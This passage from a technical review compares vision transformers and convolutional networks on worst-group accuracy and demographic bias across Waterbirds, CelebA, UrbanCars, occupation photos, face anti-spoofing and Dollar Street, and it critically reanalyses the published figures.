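The fine-tuning recipes also differed. The transformers used a learning rate of 0.03 and the BiT networks used 0.003. With batches of 512 images and a training set of 4,795, ViT-S trained for 1,000 steps (about 107 epochs), the base-sized ViT-B for 2,000 steps, and the BiT networks for 500 steps (about 53 epochs). Training time matters most for the rare groups. In a separate experiment with ViT-S, average test accuracy stopped rising after about 30 epochs, but accuracy on the conflict examples kept improving until about epoch 50. The BiT networks classified every training image correctly, so they weren't obviously undertrained, but longer training might still have narrowed the difference.

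The transformers' lead is smaller on a second measure. Ghosal and colleagues pasted each of 11,788 birds onto a water background and a land background, then counted how often a network that had classified one image of the pair correctly gave the same answer for the other. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, this consistency was 93.9% for ViT-B and 92.9% for the largest BiT network, while their worst-group accuracies were 89.3% and 80.5%. The Waterbirds training, validation and test sets contain 11,788 birds in total, so about 41% of the pairs must show birds from the training set. This probably makes every network look more consistent than it would be on new birds.

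### The revised comparison

In the journal version of the study, published in 2023, Ghosal and colleagues replaced DeiT with DeiT-III, which has nearly the same architecture but a newer pretraining recipe. They also added Swin and ConvNeXt. This table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for each transformer and the convolutional network closest to it in size:

| Transformer / convolutional network | After ImageNet-21k | Difference | After ImageNet-1k | Difference |
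|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-S / BiT-R50x1 | 76.2% / 75.1% | +1.1 | 65.1% / 63.5% | +1.6 |
| Swin-T / ConvNeXt-T | 78.5% / 69.6% | +8.9 | 50.7% / 63.2% | −12.5 |
| Swin-S / ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% / 74.2% | +9.0 | 62.5% / 67.6% | −5.1 |
| Swin-B / ConvNeXt-B | 87.5% / 76.7% | +10.8 | 61.7% / 66.1% | −4.4 |

The accuracy gap between the transformer and the ResNet no longer changes sign when the transformer is DeiT-III. The two are about equally accurate after either kind of pretraining, and both lose about 11 points with the smaller pretraining set. DeiT-III-S also scores 18.4 points higher than DeiT-S after ImageNet-1k pretraining, although both have 21.8 million parameters. This difference comes mostly from the pretraining recipe and is larger than the 16.8 points that seemed to separate the two families in the original table.

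At all three sizes, Swin still trails ConvNeXt after ImageNet-1k pretraining and leads it after ImageNet-21k, so the original reversal was not limited to DeiT. The comparison is a good one because Liu, Mao and colleagues modelled ConvNeXt on Swin, and the two models have almost the same number of parameters. However, the fine-tuning settings may not have suited ConvNeXt. After ImageNet-21k, ConvNeXt-T had an average accuracy of 90.3% on Waterbirds, below the 92.1% of the older BiT-R50x1, even though ConvNeXt is the more accurate design on ImageNet. With better settings, Swin's lead after ImageNet-21k would shrink and its deficit after ImageNet-1k would grow.

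The reversal on grey hair also disappears in the journal version. DeiT-III-S has higher worst-group accuracy than BiT-R50x1 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k (88.7% vs. 87.7%) and on ImageNet-1k (85.8% vs. 83.1%). This is partly because BiT-R50x1's ImageNet-1k result fell nearly eight points between versions, from 90.9% in the preprint to 83.1%. Differences of a few points on this task are therefore weak evidence that one family is better than the other.

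The skew is also milder in the grey-hair task than in the usual blond-hair task. One in five grey-haired people in the training images is a woman, but only about one in 17 blond people is a man. ViT-B reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on grey hair, while the best of 78 networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained on blond hair reached 51%. This difference is due far more to the tasks than to the networks.

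### Learning from a few conflict examples

A transformer could do better on rare groups because pretraining gave it better features, or because it learns more from the rare images during fine-tuning. To separate these explanations, Ghosal and colleagues froze the pretrained networks and trained only a linear classifier on top, using the biased Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy was 35.9% for ViT-S and 62.1% for BiT-R50x1. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, ViT-S scored higher than BiT-R50x1. They conclude that the transformer's robustness does not simply come from strong pretrained features.

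However, the linear classifier on BiT had much more freedom to fit the data, because BiT passes 2,048 features to its final layer and ViT-S passes only 384. The classifier on BiT got 98.0% of the worst group's training images right, compared with only 39.3% for the one on ViT-S. The low test accuracy of ViT-S may therefore reflect the small number of features as much as their content.

Ghosal and colleagues then removed more and more of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy fell for both ViT-S and BiT-R50x1, but ViT-S stayed ahead throughout. With 90% of these images gone, the BiT network was close to random guessing. The researchers attribute the transformer's advantage to better generalisation from rare examples. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but ViT-S started ten points ahead and had its own fine-tuning recipe, so the experiment can't show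 that self-attention caused its lead.

In a related test in the journal version, Ghosal and colleagues shrank all four groups together. With a quarter of the images, DeiT-III-S scored 63.7% and BiT-R50x1 scored 63.1%. With a tenth, which left five waterbirds on land, they scored 54.9% and 49.3%. The transformer had a clear lead only on the smallest set, and both networks lost more than 20 points compared with the full dataset. Extra conflict examples helped each network far more than switching to the other would have.

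### A test of global attention

To test whether long-range attention explains the robustness of ViT-B, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned it normally, then applied a mask during testing that let each patch attend only to patches within a set distance. The class token, an extra element whose final state the network uses to classify the image, could still attend to every patch. Worst-group accuracy fell on both Waterbirds and CelebA as the limit tightened. At a distance of two, the network misclassified every test image in the smallest group. The researchers concluded that global attention plays a crucial role in robustness.

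That conclusion doesn't follow, because the mask was applied only after training. Every layer of ViT-B had adapted to inputs that combined information from the whole image. The mask changed those inputs, and each layer passed the disturbance on to the next. Accuracy can therefore collapse even if a network trained with local attention would have done just as well. That accuracy dropped first on the rare groups is unsurprising, since a damaged network is likely to rely on the easier cue.

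The masking test is absent from the journal version, and a better test would train a network with local attention from the start. Swin comes close because each layer restricts attention to small windows. Swin-B reached 87.5% on Waterbirds after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, within two points of ViT-B. Park and Kim also trained ViTs with local windows that did well, but they did not measure gaps between groups.

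### A sweep of 78 networks

Izmailov and colleagues tested a much larger set of networks, fine-tuning 78 models on Waterbirds with several kinds of pretraining. The models included ResNets, DenseNets, VGG networks, ConvNeXts, ViTs, DeiTs and BEiTs (transformers that learn to fill in hidden parts of images). They saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-L reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, practically equal to the 89.3% (standard deviation 2.0 points) of Ghosal and colleagues' ViT-B. ConvNeXt-L has more than twice as many parameters as ViT-B, so the two aren't matched in size, but the result shows that a network can reach this accuracy without attention.

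In the sweep, networks with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy, whatever their family. The relation was loose for standard training, where many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% on Waterbirds despite different averages. On blond hair, the best accuracy on the worst group, which was also the rarest, was 51%, about the same as random guessing. It came from a ResNet-101, an old convolutional network with modest pretraining on ImageNet-1k, whose average accuracy of 95.45% was below the 96.2% of the largest ConvNeXt.

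All 78 networks shared one fine-tuning recipe on Waterbirds: 100 epochs, batches of 32 images and an initial learning rate of 0.003. This removes one difference between the families, but the comparison still isn't neutral, because the settings came from earlier experiments and were not tuned. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that they led to poor results for some of the ViTs. A shared recipe is the right choice for predicting what happens when someone changes only the network. Finding out what each architecture can achieve requires tuning each one separately, with the same number of attempts.

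Waterbirds also has a particular weakness as a test of pretrained networks. According to Izmailov and colleagues, many of its species are classes in ImageNet-21k (which they call ImageNet-22k). A network pretrained on ImageNet-21k has therefore already been trained on the core cue, the bird, with photographs in which the background was less reliable than it is in Waterbirds. The benefit of ImageNet-21k in all these comparisons may come partly from its labelled birds rather than its size. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well networks learn features, especially after large-scale pretraining.

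### The same architecture, twenty points apart

Yang and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B on three datasets: Waterbirds, the chest X-rays of CheXpert, and NICO++, which shows 60 kinds of object in contexts such as grass, water or dim light. These are the worst-group accuracies after standard training. The researchers chose settings and checkpoints without group labels, by the accuracy on the worst class:

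| Network | Pretraining set | Waterbirds | CheXpert | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 67.0% | 59.2% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k | 74.5% | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 49.4% | 40.4% | 33.3% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 69.9% | 47.5% | 50.0% |
| ViT-B | SWAG | 82.7% | 52.5% | 50.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the best architecture depends on the dataset and that the pretraining data have by far the biggest effect. On Waterbirds, the ResNet outperforms the transformer, ViT-B, after pretraining on either version of ImageNet, despite having less than a third as many parameters. ViT-B does better only after pretraining on SWAG, a set of 3.6 billion Instagram pictures labeled with hashtags, and no ResNet in the comparison had that pretraining.

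Transformers seem to benefit more than convolutional networks from extra pretraining. In this table, going from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k changes the transformer's margin over the ResNet from −17.6 to −4.6 points on Waterbirds, from −18.8 to +2.2 on CheXpert and from −6.7 to +10.0 on NICO++. Swin gained on ConvNeXt in the same way. Whether and when transformers overtake convolutional networks seems to depend on the task and the recipe. The NICO++ figures are weak support for this pattern because its groups have at most 50 test images, so an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about seven points.

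Extra pretraining does not always help. On CheXpert, the ResNet lost 14 points when ImageNet-21k replaced ImageNet-1k, and this loss accounts for most of the change in the transformer's relative position. The labels and the pretraining task can also outweigh a hundredfold difference in the amount of data. On Waterbirds, ViT-B scored 69.9% after pretraining on 14 million labelled images, but only 45.2% after pretraining on 2.3 billion image-caption pairs and 26.5% after pretraining on the 400 million pairs that OpenAI collected for CLIP.

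The method for choosing settings and checkpoints also affects the results. When Yang and colleagues chose them using group labels in the validation set, the ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-1k scored 76.5% on Waterbirds instead of 67.0%. On CheXpert, the ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-21k rose from 45.3% to 51.4%, which put it ahead of the corresponding ViT-B again. After ImageNet-21k pretraining, the better architecture on CheXpert therefore depends on how the model is chosen.

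Ghosal and colleagues also fine-tuned a ViT-B on Waterbirds after ImageNet-21k pretraining, and theirs scored 89.3%, compared with 69.9% for Yang and colleagues. This 19.4-point difference is nearly twice the ten points by which ViT-S beat BiT-R50x1. Both studies used the same kind of network, pretraining set, fine-tuning images and training objective, but several parts of the recipe differed. Ghosal and colleagues enlarged the images to 384 × 384 pixels, which gives 576 patches of 16 × 16, while Yang and colleagues used 224 × 224, which would give 196. A bird that fills a small part of the picture takes up about three times as many patches at the higher resolution. Ghosal and colleagues' learning rate of 0.03 was also three times the top of the range that Yang and colleagues list for ResNets, the only image networks for which they give one. Nobody has changed these settings one at a time,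 so it is unclear which matters most.

### Augmentation that helps one network and hurts another

The effect of a recipe can depend on the architecture, in which case no single recipe is fair to both. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-III-S and BiT-R50x1 on Waterbirds with several kinds of data augmentation, after pretraining both on ImageNet-21k. Mixup blends two training images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions, and random erasing blanks out a rectangle. Worst-group accuracy varied as follows:

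| Augmentation in fine-tuning | DeiT-III-S | BiT-R50x1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 76.2% | 75.1% | +1.1 |
| RandAugment | 81.2% | 78.7% | +2.5 |
| Mixup | 79.6% | 62.8% | +16.8 |
| CutMix | 77.6% | 40.8% | +36.8 |
| Random erasing | 72.5% | 75.9% | −3.4 |

With CutMix, the transformer is far more robust to spurious correlations than the ResNet, but with random erasing, the ResNet is slightly ahead. In each comparison, the two networks share the pretraining set, the fine-tuning images and the kind of augmentation, so even when data and augmentation are matched, the measured effect of architecture holds only for that recipe.

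CutMix could strengthen a background cue because a pasted rectangle may cover the whole bird while leaving most of the background visible, and the mixed label still assigns weight to the hidden bird's class. Izmailov and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why random erasing was harmful in their Waterbirds experiments. It is less clear why CutMix did not harm DeiT-III-S. Its pretraining already included strong augmentation, so the model may have learned to handle altered images before training on Waterbirds. If so, the apparent difference between attention and convolution is again partly due to pretraining.

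### Larger networks

Comparisons between families often mix in differences in size. In theory, a larger network could be worse for rare groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argued in 2020 that enlarging a network well beyond the point where it fits every training image can raise its error on minority groups. A network of that size can follow the spurious cue on most images and simply memorise the exceptions. Ghosal and colleagues tested three sizes of each network on Waterbirds, listed here from smallest to largest:

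| Network | After ImageNet-21k | After ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| BiT | 75.1%, 77.5%, 80.5% | 63.5%, 64.9%, 60.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 69.6%, 74.2%, 76.7% | 63.2%, 67.6%, 66.1% |
| Swin | 78.5%, 83.2%, 87.5% | 50.7%, 62.5%, 61.7% |
| DeiT-III | 76.2%, 80.8%, 82.5% | 65.1%, 69.8%, 69.6% |

After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, worst-group accuracy rises with every increase in size. After ImageNet-1k, the middle size is best in all four rows. Most of the declines from the middle size to the largest are too small to mean much individually, since the standard error from the test images alone is almost two points. But the original DeiT and two other transformer designs in the study showed the same pattern. This is compatible with the theory if good pretrained features make memorisation less necessary, as Ghosal and colleagues suggest. On grey hair, however, the largest BiT and DeiT-III networks outperformed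 their smaller versions even after ImageNet-1k.

Size also affects where a transformer's attention falls. In ViT-B, the patches that received the most attention were on parts of the bird, such as the beak and claws, even for a waterbird on land. In the tiny ViT, which had a worst-group accuracy of 71.7%, they were on the background when the image came from a rare group. Both networks use the same attention operation, so the operation alone does not ensure that attention falls on the bird.

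In the largest study of model size, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These models consist of an image encoder and a text encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. They can classify a picture without fine-tuning by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and choosing the closest. There is no fine-tuning set $D$, so any bias has to come from pretraining. The study measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two other tasks, classifying blond hair in CelebA and classifying cars in UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars while both the background and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, may point to the wrong answer.

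Across all 194 models, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and performance was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. The corresponding correlations for the amount of training data were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41. These figures suggest that larger models are better for blond men, but larger models also tend to have more and better training data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore picked out 11 sets of models that differed only in the size of the ViT, which gave 26 comparisons:

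| Test | Mean effect of a larger ViT | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.6 points | 25 of 26 |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | −0.6 points | at most 10 of 26 |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | −4.2 points | 12 of 26 |

The apparent benefit on CelebA vanishes once the data are the same. On UrbanCars, larger models do better about as often as they do worse, with large variation in both directions. Size is therefore an unreliable remedy, although the negative average does not show that larger models are generally worse. This agrees with only half of the results on Waterbirds, where size helped after ImageNet-21k pretraining, but those networks were also fine-tuned on images that included some conflict examples.

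Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered set of about two billion samples, had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion. The two groups of models also differ in architecture, so Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing the 25-point gap to filtering alone. Some of the gap probably comes from the data, because in seven sets of models that differed only in their training data, the larger and better-filtered datasets tended to give better results.

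The study also found that patch size, a purely architectural choice, had an effect. In matched comparisons, increasing a ViT's patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average. The larger patches divide a 224 × 224 pixel image into 49 patches instead of 196, which may make it harder to separate the car from the objects around it. But two ViTs that differed by only 0.1 points on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group in UrbanCars. Because accuracy varies so widely within one architecture family, knowing a model's family is of little help in predicting its accuracy on rare groups.

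### Training from scratch

Training from random weights is the most direct way to remove the influence of pretraining, but on Waterbirds the resulting models perform too badly to allow a comparison of architectures. Ghosal and colleagues trained three ViTs and three BiT networks this way, and all six fitted every training image but misclassified nearly all the test images in the worst group. A fair comparison without pretraining needs a larger dataset or an easier task.

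Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, used such a dataset, although they studied changes over time rather than groups within one period. The dataset, Yearbook, contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school students from 1905 to 2013, labelled by sex. They trained plain MLPs, simple convolutional networks, ResNets and ViTs from scratch, each in three sizes and with five random seeds, using the same images and optimiser for every network. They trained the networks on all portraits up to a certain year, then tested them on held-out portraits from the same period and on later ones. The skew resembles what Yang and colleagues describe as attributes missing from the training set, since later hairstyles and clothes do not appear in the earlier portraits.

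The medium and large convolutional networks were about 92.8% accurate on their own period and lost about 14 points on later years. The smallest MLP was 69.3% accurate and lost only 7.1 points. ViTs' accuracy on their own period fell between the two. Holzinger and Colletti explain the pattern by the strength of the inductive bias. Convolutional networks pick out small, highly informative details, which are also the ones that change with fashion. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the output were concentrated on the eyes for a large convolutional network and covered the whole frame, including the background, for an MLP.

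The MLP's smaller drop in accuracy may not show that a weaker inductive bias makes a network more robust, because the MLP also had less accuracy to lose. The two labels are about equally common, so guessing gives 50%. The MLP started 19.3 points above that level and lost 37% of this advantage on later portraits, ending at about 62% accuracy. The large convolutional network started 42.8 points above it and lost 32%, ending at about 79%. Measured this way, the MLP was slightly less robust, and its drop in points was smaller mostly because it had learned less.

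Size still complicates the comparison because Holzinger and Colletti did not match parameter counts across families, and the smallest MLPs, convolutional networks and ResNets all lost less accuracy over time than their larger versions. They used the same optimiser for every network, which may have suited some families better than others. They also tested nine pretrained networks with frozen features, including convolutional networks and transformers. These lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points, all less than the large convolutional network trained from scratch, but they were less accurate to begin with.

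## Group gaps when different architectures learn from the same images

*Biased Attention* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2023) makes the most direct claim that one architecture family amplifies social bias more than another. It compared four convolutional networks with four ViTs on photographs of people in different occupations and concluded that the ViTs amplified gender bias more. Other comparisons, on faces, household objects, heart scans and clothing, have mixed results on which family has the larger gaps, and few of them changed only the architecture.

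### Gender and occupation

Mandal and colleagues collected photographs through Google searches for "CEO", "engineer", "nurse" and "school teacher". They built two training sets of 3,600 images each, with 900 per occupation. One had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. In the other, 90% of the CEOs and engineers were men, and 90% of the nurses and teachers were women. They fine-tuned the eight networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, five times on each set, which made 80 models. They then tested the models on 1,200 images balanced by gender.

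Their measure, Accuracy Difference, compares the overall test accuracy of a network after balanced and after skewed training:

$$\Delta=\left|\text{acc}_{\text{balanced}}-\text{acc}_{\text{skewed}}\right|.$$

The difference in accuracy between balanced and skewed training averaged 0.17 for the ViTs and 0.11 for the convolutional networks. Mandal and colleagues also expressed each difference as a percentage of the accuracy after balanced training, so dividing the difference by this percentage gives that accuracy. For VGG16, it is 0.10 / 0.184, or about 0.54. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation and assume that the skew lowered accuracy. They are approximate because the published figures are rounded averages over five runs.

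| Network | Accuracy Difference | As a share of balanced accuracy | Accuracy after balanced training | Accuracy after skewed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.18 | 24% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| VGG16 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Xception | 0.06 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 39% | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.18 | 39% | 0.46 | 0.28 |
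| ViT-L/16 | 0.13 | 31% | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.20 | 42% | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Even after balanced training, the ViTs were less accurate than every convolutional network. After skewed training, their accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing among four occupations.

A classifier that recognised only gender would also score 25%. Suppose that it answers "CEO" or "engineer" at random for every man, and "nurse" or "school teacher" at random for every woman:

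| Test images | Gender only | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Male CEOs and engineers | 50% | 25% |
| Male nurses and teachers | 0% | 25% |
| Female CEOs and engineers | 0% | 25% |
| Female nurses and teachers | 50% | 25% |
| All images | 25% | 25% |

Accuracy Difference therefore can't distinguish a network that learned a gender shortcut from one that learned nothing. Neither can overall accuracy for men and women separately, since both are 25% in both columns. Accuracy for each gender within each occupation would distinguish the two networks, as would accuracy on new images with the same skew as the training set, where the gender rule scores 45% and guessing scores 25%.

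A gender shortcut seems the more likely explanation, because the same networks learned something from an equal number of balanced images. If so, the ViTs lost most of what they had learned, since their advantage over guessing shrank by 77% to 92%, compared with 17% to 37% for the convolutional networks. The difference between the families is even larger by this measure than in the averages of 0.17 and 0.11.

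The fine-tuning schedule may still account for much of the difference. For the convolutional networks, Mandal and colleagues trained new final layers, then the last two convolutional blocks. For the ViTs, they trained the new layers for up to twice as long, then the whole network at a very small learning rate, with a stricter early-stopping rule. The ViTs' low accuracy on balanced data suggests that this schedule did not suit them. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues found that amplification is strongest early in training, so an undertrained network may look more biased than it would after better training. The validation images also had the same skew as the training images, so the stopping rule could favor a network that relied on gender.

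All four ViTs ended at nearly the same accuracy, so the differences in their bias scores mostly reflect how well they did on balanced data. ViT-L/32 counts as the most biased network in the study partly because it was the most accurate ViT after balanced training. Mandal and colleagues instead attribute the higher scores of the two ViTs with 32 × 32 patches to patch size, because they think larger patches capture more global information.

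The paper calls the difference between the families significant, but their ranges overlap, and ResNet-152 had a larger Accuracy Difference than two of the ViTs. There are 70 ways to divide the eight rounded values into two groups of four, and in 4 of them the "ViT" group's average is at least as high as the real one. Chance alone would therefore produce a ViT average at least this high about 6% of the time.

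### Gender associations in the same networks

Mandal and colleagues also checked whether each network's features for an occupation were more similar to its features for men or for women. They added up the sizes of these differences over the four occupations:

| | Convolutional networks | ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Faces visible, skewed training | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Faces visible, balanced training | 0.21 | 0.58 |
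| Faces blacked out, skewed training | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Faces blacked out, balanced training | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The ViTs had stronger associations in three of the four rows. In the last row, the convolutional networks unexpectedly had stronger gender associations after balanced training than after skewed training. Each run used only a handful of images, so this may be noise. The scores are also hard to compare between networks. If one network gives all images similar features and another gives them widely spread features, the second will show larger differences even when its associations are no stronger.

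A third test used CLIP, which OpenAI released with either a ResNet or a ViT as its image encoder. Four versions, none of them fine-tuned, classified images of men and women into 100 occupations. For women, the three most frequent answers made up 49% and 56% of the total with the two ResNet encoders, and 54% and 63% with the two ViTs. The two encoders in each family therefore differ by 7 and 9 points, more than the 6-point difference between the family averages. For men, the family averages were almost equal. This measure shows how concentrated the answers are, which isn't the same as how stereotyped they are. For example, one of the three most frequent answers for men with ViT-B/32 was "hairdresser".

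Mandal and colleagues suggest that global attention lets ViTs pick up signs of gender from the whole image, but they did not test this. They also describe Park and Kim's finding about frequencies inconsistently, with self-attention as the high-pass filter and convolution as the low-pass one in their background section. When they discuss the blacked-out faces, they describe convolution as the high-pass filter, as Park and Kim found.

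### Telling real faces from fake ones

Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about transformers in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*. They studied systems that check whether a camera is facing a live person or a fake, such as a printed photograph, replayed video or mask. An earlier comparison of 29 face-identification architectures partly motivated their study. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a DeiT-S, both pretrained on ImageNet, and trained a tiny ViT from scratch. The training images showed African and East Asian people, and Central Asian people appeared only in the test.

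The error measure is the average of two rates, the share of fakes that the system accepts and the share of genuine faces that it rejects:

| Network | African | East Asian | Gap | Central Asian (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.10 points | 5.22% |
| DeiT-S | 0.66% | 0.53% | 0.13 points | 1.45% |
| Tiny ViT from scratch | 1.35% | 0.41% | 0.94 points | 1.05% |

In an experiment by Ntung and colleagues, ResNet-18 had a slightly smaller gap between African and East Asian faces than DeiT-S and made fewer errors on both groups. They emphasise that DeiT-S reduced the gap by 83%, from 0.75 to 0.13 points, but the 0.75 comes from an earlier paper on a system that classified faces from hand-designed texture features, without a neural network. It is also a gap in accuracy, while the 0.13 is a gap in the average of two error rates.

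The difference between 0.10 and 0.13 points is too small to favour either network. Each network accepted fakes at the same rate for both groups, so the gaps come entirely from rejected genuine faces. Splitting the data by person leaves roughly 100 people per group for evaluation, and a few of them could account for the gap. Ntung and colleagues also adjusted contrast and brightness more strongly for African faces before giving the images to any network, so the gaps are what remained after that correction.

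The tiny ViT, which had no pretraining, had an error rate 3.3 times as high for African faces as for East Asian ones. Ntung and colleagues conclude that a transformer architecture does not guarantee fairness without pretraining. Yet the tiny ViT also had the lowest error rate of the three models on Central Asian faces. Restarting its training could lower its overall accuracy from 96% to 92%, so a single run is weak evidence of its usual gap between groups.

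The best evidence for DeiT-S is its result on Central Asian faces, the unseen group. It rejected 2.89% of genuine faces in that group, while ResNet-18 rejected 10.44%. Ntung and colleagues attribute the difference to self-attention, which they think relies less on skin texture than convolution does.

Much of the difference comes from the decision threshold. Neither network accepted any fakes in this test, so both could have been more lenient. If each network used the threshold where its two error rates are equal, ResNet-18 would reject 1.9% of genuine faces and DeiT-S 0.86%. DeiT-S's lead would shrink from 7.5 points to about one. But finding these thresholds requires labelled images from the new group, which someone who installs the system may not have. That user would be left with the higher rejection rate, even though a different threshold would correct most of it without a change of architecture.

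### Seven sets of faces

The choice of test images can even determine which group appears disadvantaged. In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested how well networks predict a person's annotated gender from a face. They combined ten models, four loss functions and seven test sets into 266 configurations. The models were variants of three systems: a small convolutional network, a face-recognition ViT, and InstructBLIP, which connects a large ViT to a language model. The researchers trained or fine-tuned all ten on Adience, a set of about 17,000 faces.

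Disparity here means men's accuracy minus women's. It was as large as 40 points in either direction for the small convolutional network and stayed within about 12 points for InstructBLIP. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that larger models may be the key to reducing disparity. But the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of pretraining and model size. The convolutional network learned from Adience alone, while the other two systems had extensive pretraining, and the models range from 8 million to 7 billion parameters.

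Results from a ResNet-34 in the same study suggest that pretraining matters a great deal. Other researchers had trained this convolutional network on FairFace to reduce bias. Without further training, its disparity was below 7 points on five of the six other test sets. The exception was FARFace, a set of photographs of cricketers, mostly from the Global South, where the disparity was 16.4 points. Fine-tuning on Adience reduced this to 12.8 points, but Jaiswal and colleagues picked the best loss function separately for each test set, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

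FARFace and CelebSET both contain equal numbers of men and women, but the networks were generally less accurate for women on FARFace and for men on CelebSET. Someone who tested a network on only one of these sets could therefore conclude that it was biased against women or against men, depending on the set. CelebSET consists of Hollywood actors, and Jaiswal and colleagues point out that these actors may also have appeared in the pretraining data of the larger models.

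Details within one architecture could also reverse the gap between men and women. A ViT produces a list of features for each patch and another for the class token. When the final layers used only the class token, accuracy was mostly lower for men. When they used the average over all patches, it was mostly lower for women, except on the two celebrity datasets. The attention layers were the same in both cases. In the small convolutional network, the alternatives to the usual loss tended to raise women's accuracy and lower men's when the network had shortcuts, and to do the opposite when it didn't.

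### One architecture with different training objectives

To judge how much an architecture contributes, it helps to know how much a network's bias can vary when the architecture stays the same. Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, measured associations in the features of transformers without comparing them with convolutional networks. One of their 15 tests asks whether images of men are closer to images of careers, and images of women closer to images of family life. For each image, $s$ is its average similarity to the career images minus its average similarity to the family images. The effect size is

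$$d=\frac{\text{mean of } s \text{ for men}-\text{mean of } s \text{ for women}}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all these images}}.$$

A value of zero means no difference. Because of the division, the result doesn't depend on how widely a network spreads its features. Mandal and colleagues' scores did depend on this spread, which was a problem.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the same ViT architecture from scratch on ImageNet with two different objectives. MoCo teaches a network to give similar features to altered versions of the same image, and MAE teaches the network to fill in hidden parts of an image. The career and family association was 1.25 with MoCo and 0.50 with MAE. Differences in the objective and other training settings can therefore more than double the association.

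Adding images in which an image generator had changed people's gender lowered the association to 1.04 with MoCo but raised it slightly, to 0.55, with MAE. The same correction to the data can therefore affect two networks differently even if they share an architecture.

Brinkmann and colleagues also report that transformers trained on the same data can have opposite biases. Their table supports this for DINO and MAE, two ViTs trained without labels, which it lists with the same pretraining set. On a test of whether images of European Americans or Native Americans are closer to pleasant images, DINO scored +0.84 and MAE scored −1.15. Their text instead cites MAE and MoCo as having opposite associations, but MoCo's score in the table is −0.66, the same sign as MAE's, and those two networks had different pretraining data.

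Larger models had weaker associations on average, but the trend was uneven. Across three MAE networks, from smallest to largest, the average absolute effect size was 0.74, 0.76 and 0.63, and most of the final drop came from a single test, about body weight. In iGPT, a transformer that learns to predict an image pixel by pixel, the average fell steadily from 0.78 to 0.53, but 5 of the 15 associations changed direction between the smallest and largest models. Associations were also weaker at higher image resolutions, while patch size had no consistent effect.

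These associations show that a difference between one ViT and one ResNet could easily come from the training objective. They are not themselves group gaps, since a classifier built on the features may ignore them and fine-tuning may change them.

### Household objects around the world

In *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) compared a ViT with TResNet, a convolutional network. Both models had the same pretraining and fine-tuning data, the larger version of ImageNet. They tested the models on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of homes and everyday objects from many countries, grouped into Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe.

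For each kind of object, the researchers measured average precision, which summarises how well a network ranks images that contain the object above images that don't. It depends on how common the object is in each region's photographs. If a share $\alpha$ of the images contains the object, and the network detects it in a share $\text{TPR}$ of those images but also reports it in a share $\text{FPR}$ of the others, then

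$$\text{precision}=\frac{\alpha\,\text{TPR}}{\alpha\,\text{TPR}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose that in every region, a network detects 80% of bookcases and wrongly reports a bookcase in 5% of images without one. Its precision is 94% in a region where half the images contain a bookcase and 64% in a region where a tenth do. The 30-point gap comes from how often bookcases appear in each region's images, since the network's error rates are the same in both.

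For each object, Hall, Chern and colleagues drew four images without it for every image with it in each region, and dropped objects with fewer than 30 images per region. Many regional gaps shrank for both networks. The difference between the two networks changed in size for some objects, such as shower curtains and combs. It reversed for bookcases, where the network that had seemed fairer now had the larger gap.

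The researchers also had to match Dollar Street's labels to the networks' classes. The ViT's gap for Africa was larger when they used classes from the smaller version of ImageNet than from the larger one. So even with matched training data, how two architectures rank can depend on how the tester samples and labels the test images.

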